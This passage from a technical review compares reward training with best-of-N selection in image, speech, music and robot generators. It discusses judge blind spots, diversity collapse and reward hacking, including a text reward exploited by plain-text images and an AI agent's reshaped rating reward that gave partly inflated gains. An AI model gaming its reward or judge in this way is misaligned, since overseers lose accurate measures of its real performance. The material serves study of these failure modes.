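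Bhatnagar estimated the number of clearly different pictures among 32 for the same prompt. The estimate was 4.9 for the base model at its usual guidance setting, 4.3 at the stronger setting he chose for best-of-N, and 3.1 after training. Among eight correct pictures, the drop was smaller, from 2.6 at the stronger setting to 2.2 after training.

Pass@k can't detect this kind of loss. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that pass@k depends only on how probable a correct output is, so a model that can produce only one correct picture for a prompt can have the same pass@k as one that can produce a thousand different ones.

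This loss of variety alone does not explain the reversal on GenEval2. QUPO's pictures are also less varied than the base model's, yet its best of 128 is better. On a measure of visual difference between pictures for the same prompt, the base model scores 0.70, QUPO 0.65 and Flow-GRPO 0.58. Variety helps a user who generates many pictures only if some of the unusual ones are good.

### Training without the KL penalty

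Liu and colleagues released a second Flow-GRPO model, trained without the KL penalty. Averaged over GenEval, the two models score almost the same. By Zhang and Liu's strict rule, 91% of pictures are correct with the penalty and 92% without it. Scores on position prompts are also close, at 94% with the penalty and 92% without, so the layout skill doesn't depend on it.

Individual prompts tell a different story. On 117 of the 553, the success rates of the two models differ by more than ten percentage points, with 62 of them better without the penalty and 55 worse. The table gives some of the largest differences, as successes in 32 samples:

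| Prompt | Base model | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |

Without the penalty, the model stopped drawing the purple bear as a toy and drew an animal, which the detector accepts. It drew the brown orange as a dried slice. But ten prompts scored more than ten points below the base model, compared with one when the penalty was used. Every picture also took on the same pale background, and different seeds gave almost the same composition. The reward doesn't measure backgrounds or variety, so nothing discouraged these changes.

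The base model succeeded in making the sandwich white in 9 of 32 pictures, but after training it succeeded in only 1. The prompt was not in the training set, so the loss is a side effect of updates made for other prompts. The layout skill spreads to new prompts in the same way.

The averages match only on GenEval. Bhatnagar found that a Flow-GRPO model trained without the penalty was so much less accurate on his new prompts that it did no better than the best of 16 pictures from the base model. The drift does no harm on the benchmark's own prompts but seems to do harm on prompts less like them.

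### How one model can gain a skill and lose rare successes

The released Flow-GRPO model does much better than the base model on position prompts, but worse on GenEval2 when both generate 128 images. These results are compatible because they come from different prompts, and the same tendency probably explains both.

Zhang and Liu found that, on position prompts, the trained model puts each object in its proper place with a clear gap between them and little in the background, and the picture hardly varies from seed to seed. This layout is what "a dog right of a tie" needs, whereas the base model keeps drawing a dog wearing a tie. No such standard layout works for a prompt with ten requirements. The base model's pictures vary more, and occasionally one meets nearly all the requirements by chance. A model that draws similar pictures from every seed has fewer such chances.

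A made-up example shows how the average success rate can rise while most prompts get worse. Suppose the base model succeeds on 3% of seeds for each of ten complex prompts. Training raises one prompt to 40% and lowers the other nine to 0.5%, so the average rises from 3% to more than 4%. But if we generate 128 pictures per prompt and always pick a successful one when there is one, the base model solves 98% of the prompts and the trained model only 53%.

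Difficulty alone doesn't produce a reversal. On the 156 of Bhatnagar's prompts that were hardest for either model, the trained model still led by 14 points in pass@128, according to his automatic judges. Many of those prompts ask for a colour together with a position, two things the model was trained on. The base model does better on prompts that ask for specific numbers of two kinds of object, such as "four skateboards and two baseball bats", which require something that training never rewarded. Rath and colleagues found a similar limit in a small language model, whose gains on easier mathematics problems disappeared on the hardest ones.

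Wording may also contribute to the reversal. Unlike GenEval2's prompts, Bhatnagar's hard prompts follow the training template, and rewording alone cut Flow-GRPO's lead on simple prompts by about half. Rewriting GenEval2's prompts in the style of the training set would show how much of the reversal comes from unfamiliar wording and how much from the number of requirements in each prompt.

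## Successes that exist only in the judge's verdict

In the studies of Flow-GRPO, a detector or a vision-language model determined most of the successes and failures. Both sometimes pass a wrong picture, and the image generator then gets the same reward as for a correct one. The harm depends less on how often the judge is wrong than on whether it is wrong about the same kind of picture every time.

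### Random errors and repeatable errors

Suppose 5% of a model's pictures for a prompt are correct, and the judge passes 90% of the correct pictures and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, the judge passes 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 32% of the passed pictures are correct, so most of the rewards go to wrong pictures.

Training on the passed pictures still works. Suppose the new model draws correct and wrong pictures in the same proportions as the passed set, and the judge's errors on the new pictures are also random. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct picture by 90/10 = 9, and the true success rate rises from 5% to 32%, then 81%, then 97%. Even a judge that passed 60% of correct pictures and 40% of wrong ones would raise the success rate above 50% in eight rounds.

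In the next example, the judge has a blind spot. Again 5% of the pictures are correct, but another 10% contain a blue smudge that the judge misclassifies as an umbrella. It always passes both kinds and rejects everything else. After one round, a third of the pictures are correct and two thirds show the smudge. Every picture now passes, so all the rewards are equal and further rounds change nothing.

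| Round | Random errors: truly correct | Random errors: passed | Blind spot: truly correct | Blind spot: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% | 33% | 100% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% | 33% | 100% |

A trainer normally sees only the pass rates, which make the model that draws smudges look better throughout training. The judge's random errors average out over the rounds, but the model learns to produce images that trigger the repeatable ones.

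Even a much smaller blind spot can eventually make most of the output wrong. Suppose the judge with random errors also passes every picture of one wrong kind, which starts at 1% of the output. The true success rate climbs to 77% by the third round and then falls, because correct pictures pass only 90% of the time and the wrong kind always passes. By round 16, fewer than half of the pictures are correct, although the pass rate has risen from 91% to 95%.

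Some judges make random errors. In the SANA 1.5 tests, for example, GPT-4o's ratings of the same picture varied between runs. A detector usually gives the same picture the same verdict, but its errors can still act like random ones if they depend on details that vary from seed to seed. Errors are dangerous when the misjudged pictures share something that the network can learn to draw.

### Two judges that err in opposite directions

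Bhatnagar's first human check shows how much verdicts on the same pictures can differ. For each of 398 prompts, people and both automatic judges assessed one picture from the trained model and one that a vision-language model had picked from 16 made by the base model.

| Judged by | Best-of-16 correct | Trained model correct | Best-of-16 minus trained, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
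| detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

Training appears well ahead of selection when measured with the detector alone, but equal to it when measured with the vision-language model alone.

The detector's main fault is that it rejects correct pictures, and it rejects the base model's more often. It passed 90% of the trained model's correct pictures but 79% of the base model's correct best-of-16 pictures. Most of the difference comes from prompts that mention a colour, where the gap is 21 points, compared with 5 on the others. The trained model's objects are smaller on average, so its higher pass rate doesn't come from drawing larger objects, which are easier to detect.

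For colours, the detector judge uses the same classifier as the training reward. Bhatnagar replaced it with one trained elsewhere, and the gap on colour prompts fell from 23 points to 21 in one human check and from 23 to 13 in the other. Sharing a network with the reward therefore explains at most part of the bias. He suggests that the trained model may have learned colours that this kind of classifier identifies easily, but he didn't test this.

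If he is right, training could have raised the measured success rate without the model drawing any more correct pictures, by making the correct ones easier for the judge to recognise. The GenEval reward was the most uneven judge. On the 258 prompts whose objects it can recognise, it put the trained model 16.7 points ahead, while people put it 5.8 points ahead.

Most of the trained model's improvement is real, though. On those 258 prompts, training raised the log-odds of a pass by 2.23 under the reward and by 1.90, about 85% as much, under Bhatnagar's two judges together.

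### Why selection collects a picker's mistakes

The vision-language judge has the opposite fault. It passed 95% of the correct pictures from both sources. It also passed 34.7% of the wrong pictures from best-of-16, but only 18.8% of those from the trained model. In a second check on newly drawn pictures, it passed 40.9% and 6.7% of the wrong ones, respectively.

The wrong pictures that a picker chooses are more likely to look right than wrong pictures in general. A picker returns the highest-scoring of 16 pictures even when all of them are wrong. Suppose that 2% of wrong pictures look right to a vision-language model. If all 16 are wrong, the chance that at least one looks right is 1 − 0.98^16, or 28%, and the picker will choose it. Picking therefore raises the share of deceptive pictures from 2% to 28% in these cases, and a judge that makes the same mistakes will pass them all.

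Changing the judge's settings or size didn't solve the problem. When Bhatnagar raised the judge's pass mark from 0.5 to 0.82, it still passed 40% of the wrong choices in the second check. A judge four times as large passed 33% and 36% of them in the two checks. The original judge and the picker both contain a Qwen3 language model, so he also tried Idefics3, which comes from another developer and uses a different language model. It passed 32% and 36%. Vision-language models in general seem to have this blind spot.

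He also offers evidence that similar models overlook each other's mistakes. By the original judge's verdicts, pickers from two other model families did 3.2 and 4.5 points worse than the picker related to that judge. This is weak support, because they also did 2.2 and 4.7 points worse when the detector had to agree, so they may simply be worse pickers.

A stricter rule, under which both of Bhatnagar's automatic judges must pass a picture, is also wrong more often when the judges select the pictures. On a sample of 80 prompts, 97% of the random base-model pictures that both judges passed were correct. But when the judges chose among eight pictures, people rejected 8.4% of the choices that both had passed. On position prompts, where correct pictures are rare, about one in five of the passed pictures was wrong.

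The problem is worst in a search for very rare successes, which is how researchers test whether the base model can solve a prompt at all. If one picture in 1,000 is correct and the judge passes one wrong picture in 100, then 1,024 tries will produce about one true success and ten false ones. Bhatnagar's judges made far fewer mistakes than that. Of the 20 prompts that only the trained model had previously solved, they credited the base model with solving 12 after 1,024 tries. A person who checked the passed pictures confirmed 10 of those 12.

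### Who is wrong about the purple bear?

In these examples, people could agree on what a correct picture was. Agreement is harder for "a purple bear", where the base model draws a toy that the detector labels "teddy bear". When Zhang and Liu rescored the pictures with "teddy bear" as the requested object, every one passed.

The fault seems to lie mostly in the benchmark, which treats one reading of an ambiguous phrase as the only correct one. The prompt didn't specify an animal or a toy. "Bear" primarily means the animal, but a purple bear is much more likely to be a toy, and a person who typed these words might well be happy with one.

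The detector doesn't count a toy bear as a bear, so by its scores the Flow-GRPO model trained without the KL penalty, which draws an animal instead, has gone from complete failure to complete success. If a toy bear does count, the base model already succeeded on this prompt 100% of the time, so training had nothing to improve and only taught the model which kind of bear the detector accepts.

Prompts like this can change the label of a whole skill. Zhang and Liu classify the gain on colours as "sharpened" with the penalty and "mixed" without it. They attribute the difference to prompts on which the model adopted the judge's interpretation.

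The other failures need case-by-case review. "A brown orange" comes out orange on every seed, which is plainly the model's mistake. Without the penalty, the model draws a dried slice, which people may or may not accept. For "a black kite and a green bear", all three models draw the kite as a bird of prey and never pass, but a black kite is a species of bird, so that half of the picture is arguably right.

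People have the same difficulty. One of Bhatnagar's prompts asked for a pink watermelon, and his first labeller passed some pictures of cut watermelons and failed others. The labellers settled such cases by writing down rules, which make verdicts consistent but still require someone to decide what the prompt means.

### When the reward rises and the pictures get worse

Reward hacking is the usual name for training that raises the score while the output gets worse by the standard the score was meant to measure. Bhatnagar lists several studies that found this in image models, including one by Hong and colleagues (2026) and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

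Text in images is an especially clear case. As Zhang and Liu describe it, Flow-GRPO's text reward gives full marks if the requested string appears anywhere in what the text reader finds, ignoring capitalization and spaces. The rest of the image doesn't affect the score. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several models trained on this reward from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They measured quality with ImageReward, which predicts human preference, on general prompts not used in training.

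| Model | Text reader's score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| before reward training | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The two models with the highest reader scores have by far the lowest ImageReward. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, but part of the drop may come from running both models without guidance, which makes even an untrained model's images worse. AWM with guidance has almost as high a reader score and loses nothing on ImageReward, so legible text doesn't require lower image quality. Zhu and colleagues do find its images over-saturated, however.

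One of their experiments shows the hacking more directly. Their method compares the model being trained with a reference copy that lags behind it. When they let the copy catch up quickly, the reward rose faster, but the model moved far from where it had started. Its pictures collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds. The text reader read the letters correctly, but the pictures no longer showed what the prompts described.

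They add a second penalty that keeps the model close to the original model run with guidance. They multiply this penalty by each picture's reward, so it barely restrains changes to low-scoring pictures but strongly restrains changes to high-scoring ones, where the model might be exploiting a loophole. They note that *GARDO* came to a similar conclusion. The finished model keeps the original ImageReward of 0.87, but its reader score is slightly lower than that of the models without such a penalty.

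In the ideal solution under a KL penalty, pictures that earn the same reward keep the proportions they had in the base model. The penalty therefore protects against loopholes that the base model rarely uses. If the base model draws a full scene with the right words a hundred times as often as the bare words, and both earn the same reward, so will the ideal trained model. But if the base model draws smudges twice as often as umbrellas, and the judge passes both, the ideal trained model will also draw smudges twice as often.

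### Which reward errors do no harm

A theory of reward errors by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, covers training without a penalty. It concerns errors that repeat, since each output has one fixed reward, right or wrong. In the simplest case, every output y has its own adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Policy-gradient training then changes the score at the rate

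π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward, and V the model's average reward.

By this equation, the more common of two outputs with the same reward gains faster. If smudges and umbrellas each counted as a single output, the smudges would go past two thirds, gaining on the umbrellas as long as any failures remained.

The equation also shows when an error is harmless. If the reward for a wrong output is too high but still below V, training still makes that output less likely. If the output is very improbable, π(y) is close to zero and the error hardly affects training. Shang and colleagues prove this second result only for a limited length of training. The longer the training, the rarer the output must be at the start for the result to hold, which fits the example of the 1% blind spot that eventually took over.

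Some of the judge's errors help training. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the mediocre output is much more likely than the best one at the start. With these correct rewards, the model moves nearly all its probability to the mediocre output and can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the model moves its probability directly to the best one.

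The reverse error, giving a bad output a middling reward, can slow training even if the best output still scores highest. Flow-GRPO's graded reward seems to be an example if only a correct layout counts as success, because it gives 0.75 to pictures with two objects in the wrong arrangement. On position prompts where the base model failed with all of its first 32 seeds, such pictures were about 19 times as common as correct ones over 128 seeds. The theory suggests that training would be delayed for a long time on prompts like these.

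Yet the released model didn't get stuck. Zhang and Liu found that after training, only 1.6% of its pictures for position prompts scored 0.75. This is probably because the theory treats one prompt at a time, whereas an image model can learn the layout from easier prompts. The theory also assumes exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network.

Shang and colleagues saw the effect in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two instructions in each answer. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it followed both taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. They also found exceptions in which partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting probabilities alone don't determine which scheme works.

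An attempt to predict which rewards work well had limited success. The experiment used 13 reward models to train language models and compared the improvement with each reward model's accuracy. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to the theory usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Checking with a different judge, and by hand

A trainer can't tell from the reward alone whether a blind spot is growing. A second judge that makes different mistakes can reveal it. During training, the trainer can use both judges to score outputs from a fixed set of prompts and look for the point where the reward keeps rising but the second judge's score stops rising or falls. In the example with the 1% blind spot, that would be after the third round.

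For comparing training with selection, Bhatnagar recommends a judge that differs in kind from both the reward and the picker. A different developer isn't enough, as the results with Idefics3 show. His own study had no automatic judge that met this condition, because the detector resembled the reward and the vision-language model resembled the picker. When both had to pass a picture, only 11% of the wrong best-of-16 pictures and 7% of the trained model's wrong ones got through. But this rule rejected too many of the base model's correct pictures, and it gave the trained model a lead of 10.1 points, nearly twice the lead people found.

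People therefore have to do the checking, and they need to look at the pictures that the picker selected, because a random sample can be falsely reassuring. Before the main comparison, someone checked 50 test pictures that both judges had passed and found all 50 correct.

The sample also has to be large enough. Bhatnagar originally planned to collect human labels on only 80 prompts. On those, best-of-16 was 1.3 points behind the trained model, but the 95% interval ran from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead, too wide to show which was better. With all 398 prompts, the interval ran from 10.3 to 0.8 points behind.

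His results for FLUX.1-dev still lack this check. Best-of-16 scores 9.2 points below the trained model with the detector judge and 0.3 points above it with the vision-language judge, almost the same split as for Stable Diffusion. If the judges make the same mistakes on FLUX.1-dev as on Stable Diffusion, people would see a gap between those two figures.

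## Speech, music and robot movement

Many models for speech, music and robot movement generate their output from random noise, as the image generators do. How far the findings about images apply to them depends on what the judge can detect, which of the model's random choices training can change, and whether chance events outside the model also affect the result. There is also much less evidence, because few studies outside images compare a trained model with the best of several outputs from its base model.

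### What a speech judge can check

Most reward training for speech uses some mix of word error rate, speaker similarity and predicted listener ratings. To measure the word error rate, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a program compares the transcript with the intended text:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the text

If the text is "put the cup left of the umbrella" and the transcript is "put the cup left of umbrella", one of seven words is missing, so the word error rate is 14%. For speaker similarity, a network turns the generated voice and a real sample into lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the lists match. Rating predictors are networks trained on recordings that people had scored, usually from 1 to 5.

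It is easier to check whether speech has the right words than whether its intonation is good, because the text determines the words but allows many good intonations. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a speech model from JD.com, shows how hard the less definite qualities are to judge. It used a language model to decide whether a voice matched a description of attributes such as age, emotion and speed. The language model's judgments matched those of nine professional audio researchers on 80% of single attributes but only 56% of overall verdicts.

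A different drawback of word errors is that good models make few of them. If every recording in a group is free of errors, word errors can't be used to rank the recordings. This is probably why the recogniser's reward became less informative late in the training of *JoyAI-Voice 2.0*. The developers first gave accuracy five times the weight of speaker similarity, then reversed the ratio. The finished model's average error rate of 2.51% was the lowest of the systems they compared, but they give no figures from before the reward stage, so it isn't clear how much the rewards contributed.

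### One trained output against the best of eight

The most direct comparison with selection comes from speech enhancement, in which a model recovers clean speech from a noisy recording. A generative model can produce clear, fluent speech with the wrong words or a different voice, and these errors are easy to miss.

Shen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AuraSE*, trained a flow model for this task. The model produced eight versions of each recording, and a combined score ranked them. Predicted sound quality made up 40% of the score, and correct words, speaker similarity and a measure of matching content made up 20% each. Training then used pairs of versions, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The table shows the results on 300 test recordings:

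| Output | Sound quality | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Matching content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model, one version | 3.204 | 8.81% | 0.758 | 0.902 |
| base model, best of eight | 3.271 | 5.87% | 0.772 | 0.900 |
| trained model, one version | 3.373 | 7.59% | 0.775 | 0.917 |

The trained model beats the best of eight on three measures, although its lead on speaker similarity is tiny. It reduces word errors only about 41% as much as selection does.

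This is only roughly an exchange rate, because the eight versions came from eight sampler settings, not from eight seeds under one setting. The picker also maximised the combined score, so one that maximised only sound quality would have found better-sounding versions. Nobody could use this picker in practice, because it compares each version with the clean recording that the user is trying to recover. In text-to-speech, by contrast, the user knows the text and can check the words, as with writing in pictures.

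Selection may do better on words because no single setting suited every recording. The most successful setting was best for 18.3% of recordings, compared with 12.5% for an even split among the eight. Selection could use whichever setting happened to preserve the words in each recording, while the trained model used one setting throughout.

People heard a smaller improvement than the automatic scores suggest. Fifteen experienced listeners rated the trained model 3.74 out of 5 on real noisy recordings and the base model 3.60, each with a margin of 0.13, so the difference might be due to chance.

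Shen and colleagues also tried using the clean recording as the better member of every pair. This raised the word error rate to 13.35%, much worse than with no reward training. The model apparently learns more from successes that resemble what it already produces than from perfect examples that are very different.

### When all the recordings are nearly as good

Reward-weighted regression works less well when the model is already good. If eight recordings of the same text score between 0.95 and 0.97, an exponential weight with τ = 1 counts the best recording only 2% more than the worst, so the model trains on its own output almost indiscriminately.

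Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GROW*, make this precise by splitting each recording's weight w(k) into the group's average weight w̄ and a deviation from it:

total loss = w̄ · Σ loss(k) + Σ (w(k) − w̄) · loss(k)

The first sum makes the model imitate all its recordings equally, and only the second depends on which recordings were better. The method removes the first sum by using the advantage from GRPO as the weight in the ordinary flow loss. The weights then average zero, and recordings that score below the group's average get a negative weight.

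They compared several rules on one text-to-speech model, DiTAR, with rewards for correct words and speaker similarity. Before reward training, DiTAR averaged a word error rate of 2.016% and a speaker similarity of 0.676 over three test sets.

| Training rule | Cut in word error rate, in points | Gain in speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| exponential weight on the reward | 0.095 | 0.000 |
| exponential weight on the reward minus the group's mean | 0.199 | −0.003 |
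| GRPO | 0.269 | 0.030 |
| GROW | 0.458 | 0.039 |

The first two rules differ only in the overall scale of each group's weights, so their 0.1-point gap suggests that small differences in this table mean little. GROW's lead over GRPO is nearly twice as large, but GRPO did slightly better on one of the three test sets.

The image studies did not establish why policy gradients often beat weighted training. Policy gradients use the individual denoising steps and also learn from failures, and either could explain the advantage. GROW never computes the probability of a denoising step, yet it did at least as well as GRPO, so learning from failures seems to matter more for this model.

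Negative weights can make training unstable, because a network can move away from a bad recording without limit. When Yang, Tan and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the model close to the original, word errors fell by only 0.134 points and similarity no longer improved.

The study measured its results with the same speech recogniser and speaker network that supplied the rewards, so part of the gain may appear only on these measures. A rating predictor that played no part in training gave about the same score before and after. Rewarding speaker similarity alone also cut word errors by 0.249 points, more than half the reduction from rewarding correct words, so the model improved on something its reward didn't measure. The study has no best-of-N comparison, so it doesn't show how many samples from the original model would match the trained one.

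Weighted training made speech much worse in an older experiment. In *DLPO*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model that generates sound waves directly, rewarding it for a high predicted listener rating. Reward-weighted regression lowered that rating from 2.90 to 2.18 and raised the word error rate from 1.5% to 8.9%. Their own method, which adds the original training loss as a restraint, raised the rating to 3.65 and cut the word error rate to 1.2%.

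A model whose reward falls during training isn't exploiting a loophole in the judge. Chen, Byun and colleagues attribute the decline to the lack of a limit on how far the model could drift. The analysis in *GROW* suggests a further reason. If most recordings had ratings near 3, their weights were nearly equal, so the model was repeatedly training on its own flawed output.

### Which part of the model a reward can reach

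Some speech models make random choices at two stages. In CosyVoice2, a language model first draws a sequence of speech tokens, which largely determine the words, and a flow model then turns the tokens into sound. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?*, had an AI agent design reward training for each part separately. They counted a recording as a bad case if its predicted rating was below 3 or its error rate was above a set limit.

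| Part trained | English word errors | Mandarin character errors | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2.85% | 1.41% | 13.4% |
| language model | 2.47% | 1.07% | 13.6% |
| flow model | 2.82% | 1.37% | 6.1% |
| both, combined afterwards | 2.49% | 1.09% | 5.4% |

The flow model's reward included the accuracy of Mandarin characters, but that accuracy hardly changed, probably because the tokens had already determined the words. A reward can make a success reliable only if training changes the part of the model that determines whether the success occurs.

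The agent also produced a clear case of an inflated reward. For Mandarin only, it included a listener-rating predictor in the flow model's reward and reshaped the predictor's score to rise steeply around 3. On ordinary Mandarin sentences, ratings rose by 0.261 on that predictor and by 0.183 on a different one that the agent never saw. On hard sentences, the gains were 0.319 and 0.204. In English, the two predictors roughly agreed, with gains of 0.121 and 0.136. About two thirds of the Mandarin gain therefore also appeared on the second predictor, and the English results make it unlikely that the gap is merely a difference in scale.

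### Music that settles on safe chords

A search found no music studies that measure pass@k or compare reward training with best-of-N. The training methods are in use, however. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), for example, describes a form of rejection sampling fine-tuning in which a model trains on the top tenth of its own samples, ranked by predicted human preference and by how well they match the prompt.

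Music has no clear errors to count, as speech has misread words, so its judges measure things that only partly define a good piece. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) trained a flow model on pairs of better and worse samples. When the only reward was the match between text and music, the match score rose from 0.33 to 0.38, but tempo variation also rose, from 7.77 to 8.40 beats per minute. Adding rewards for production quality and semantic consistency cut the variation to 6.00, although none of the three rewards measured rhythm directly. Training with all three also improved the text match and predicted quality, but the output became less like real music on a standard distance measure, which rose from 0.78 to 1.76.

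*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest report of music collapsing onto a rewarded pattern. Its models accompany a melody as someone plays it, producing chord symbols, not sound. In the table, harmony is the share of moments at which the melody note belongs to the current chord, and variety estimates how many clearly different chord sequences a model produces.

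| Chords from | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| model before reward training | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| model rewarded for fitting the melody | 0.484 | 21.0 |
| model also rewarded for realistic chords | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| the original composers | 0.727 | 27.9 |

One of the twelve musicians who played with the second model complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". Training had penalised the model for playing one chord more than four times in a row, but alternating between two chords would avoid the penalty.

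Losing some of the variety did no harm. On a separate collection of songs, the untrained model's variety was 16.4 and the composers' was 11.0, so part of the model's variety came from chords that didn't fit. But the rewarded model's variety fell to 8.4, below the composers'.

The live setting may encourage this collapse. The model has to choose each chord before it receives the note the chord will accompany, so a good match is partly luck. A few common chords fit many possible notes, so the model does well on average by staying with them. If so, the dull accompaniment is a sensible response to the reward as well as an exploit.

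Wu and colleagues found that a KL penalty was not enough, so they added a second network trained to distinguish the model's chords from composed ones, and gave the model extra reward for chords that this network classified as composed. The same training without the second network gave a harmony of 0.476 and a variety of only 20.8. The musicians also rated the model trained with the second network as quicker to adapt and easier to control than the one that played the same two chords.

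### Robots and a world that adds its own luck

Reward-weighted regression began in robotics as a way to learn motor commands, and imitating a success is also riskiest with robots. A movement may have succeeded only because a part lay a few millimetres out of place or slipped in the gripper, which is luck in the strict sense of the gambling example. New seeds are enough to show that an image generator's success was lucky, but with a robot someone would also have to repeat the same movement from the same starting position and count how often it works.

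*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that use diffusion models to choose their movements. The model uses an observation of the scene to turn noise into a short series of movements, typically four or eight. The robot carries them out, and the process repeats with a new observation. The paper's policy-gradient method, DPPO, treats all the denoising steps and movements as one long chain of decisions.

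A robot that observes its surroundings frequently can correct a movement that is going wrong, which limits the role of luck. In one task, a robot attaches a leg to a table. Before reward training, it sometimes pushed the leg down without lining it up with the hole and let go, so the leg fell over. After training, it kept adjusting a misplaced leg until it fitted. Anyone watching can see this difference, so a robot's process is easier to inspect than an image generator's, even if the reward depends only on whether the task is finished.

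DPPO also corrects for some of the luck by using a second network to estimate how much reward to expect from the current situation, then subtracting that estimate from the actual reward. Success from an easy starting position therefore earns little credit. Luck after the movement still earns credit, and its effect averages out only over many attempts.

Ren and colleagues compared DPPO with a reward-weighted method on four simulated tasks that gave a reward of 1 for completion. The weighted method did well on three but did worse than DPPO on the hardest, Transport, which requires two arms. DPPO succeeded on Transport more than 90% of the time. Weighting by advantage, which subtracts an expected reward, worked less well than weighting by reward, so the subtraction doesn't always help.

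A simpler policy, which draws each movement from a single bell curve, had a 0% success rate on Transport when it worked from camera images, and it never improved. This also fits the argument that a model learns nothing from groups without a success.

The robots differ from the image models in which denoising steps need training. Ren and colleagues trained only the last 10 of 20 steps without losing performance, whereas in Bhatnagar's experiment with pictures, most of the gain came from the early steps. Those early steps permanently set a picture's layout, and a short series of movements may have no equivalent.

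The table task also shows how a reliable success can still be an accident. Both policies trained in a simulator and then controlled a real robot with no further training:

| Policy | Success in the simulator | Success on the real robot, 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| bell curve | 88% | 0% |
| bell curve, kept close to human demonstrations | 53% | 50% |
| DPPO | not compared here | 80% |

The bell-curve policy succeeded consistently in the simulator, but its movements were jerky and failed completely on real hardware. Its skill depended on the simulator, much as an image model's skill can depend on one judge. Keeping the policy close to human demonstrations eliminated many of its successes in the simulator, but nearly all of its remaining skill transferred to the real robot. DPPO's 16 successes in 20 trials are good evidence that its skill transferred too, although the true success rate could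 be from about 56% to 94% (95% confidence interval).

Varying the conditions during training should help separate skill from luck, for the same reason that mixing "left" and "right" prompts does. A movement that works only from one starting position will then fail on many attempts and earn less reward. The variation also makes the task harder. When the simulator varied the starting positions more widely, the bell-curve policy's success rate fell to zero in almost every run, while DPPO continued to improve.

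Robot training methods have changed since 2024, so the weaknesses that Ren and colleagues found in weighted training may not apply to the newest systems. *STARE-VLA* (2025) applies reinforcement learning in stages to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains general-purpose robot models, and cites work on models that improve by generating their own training data.
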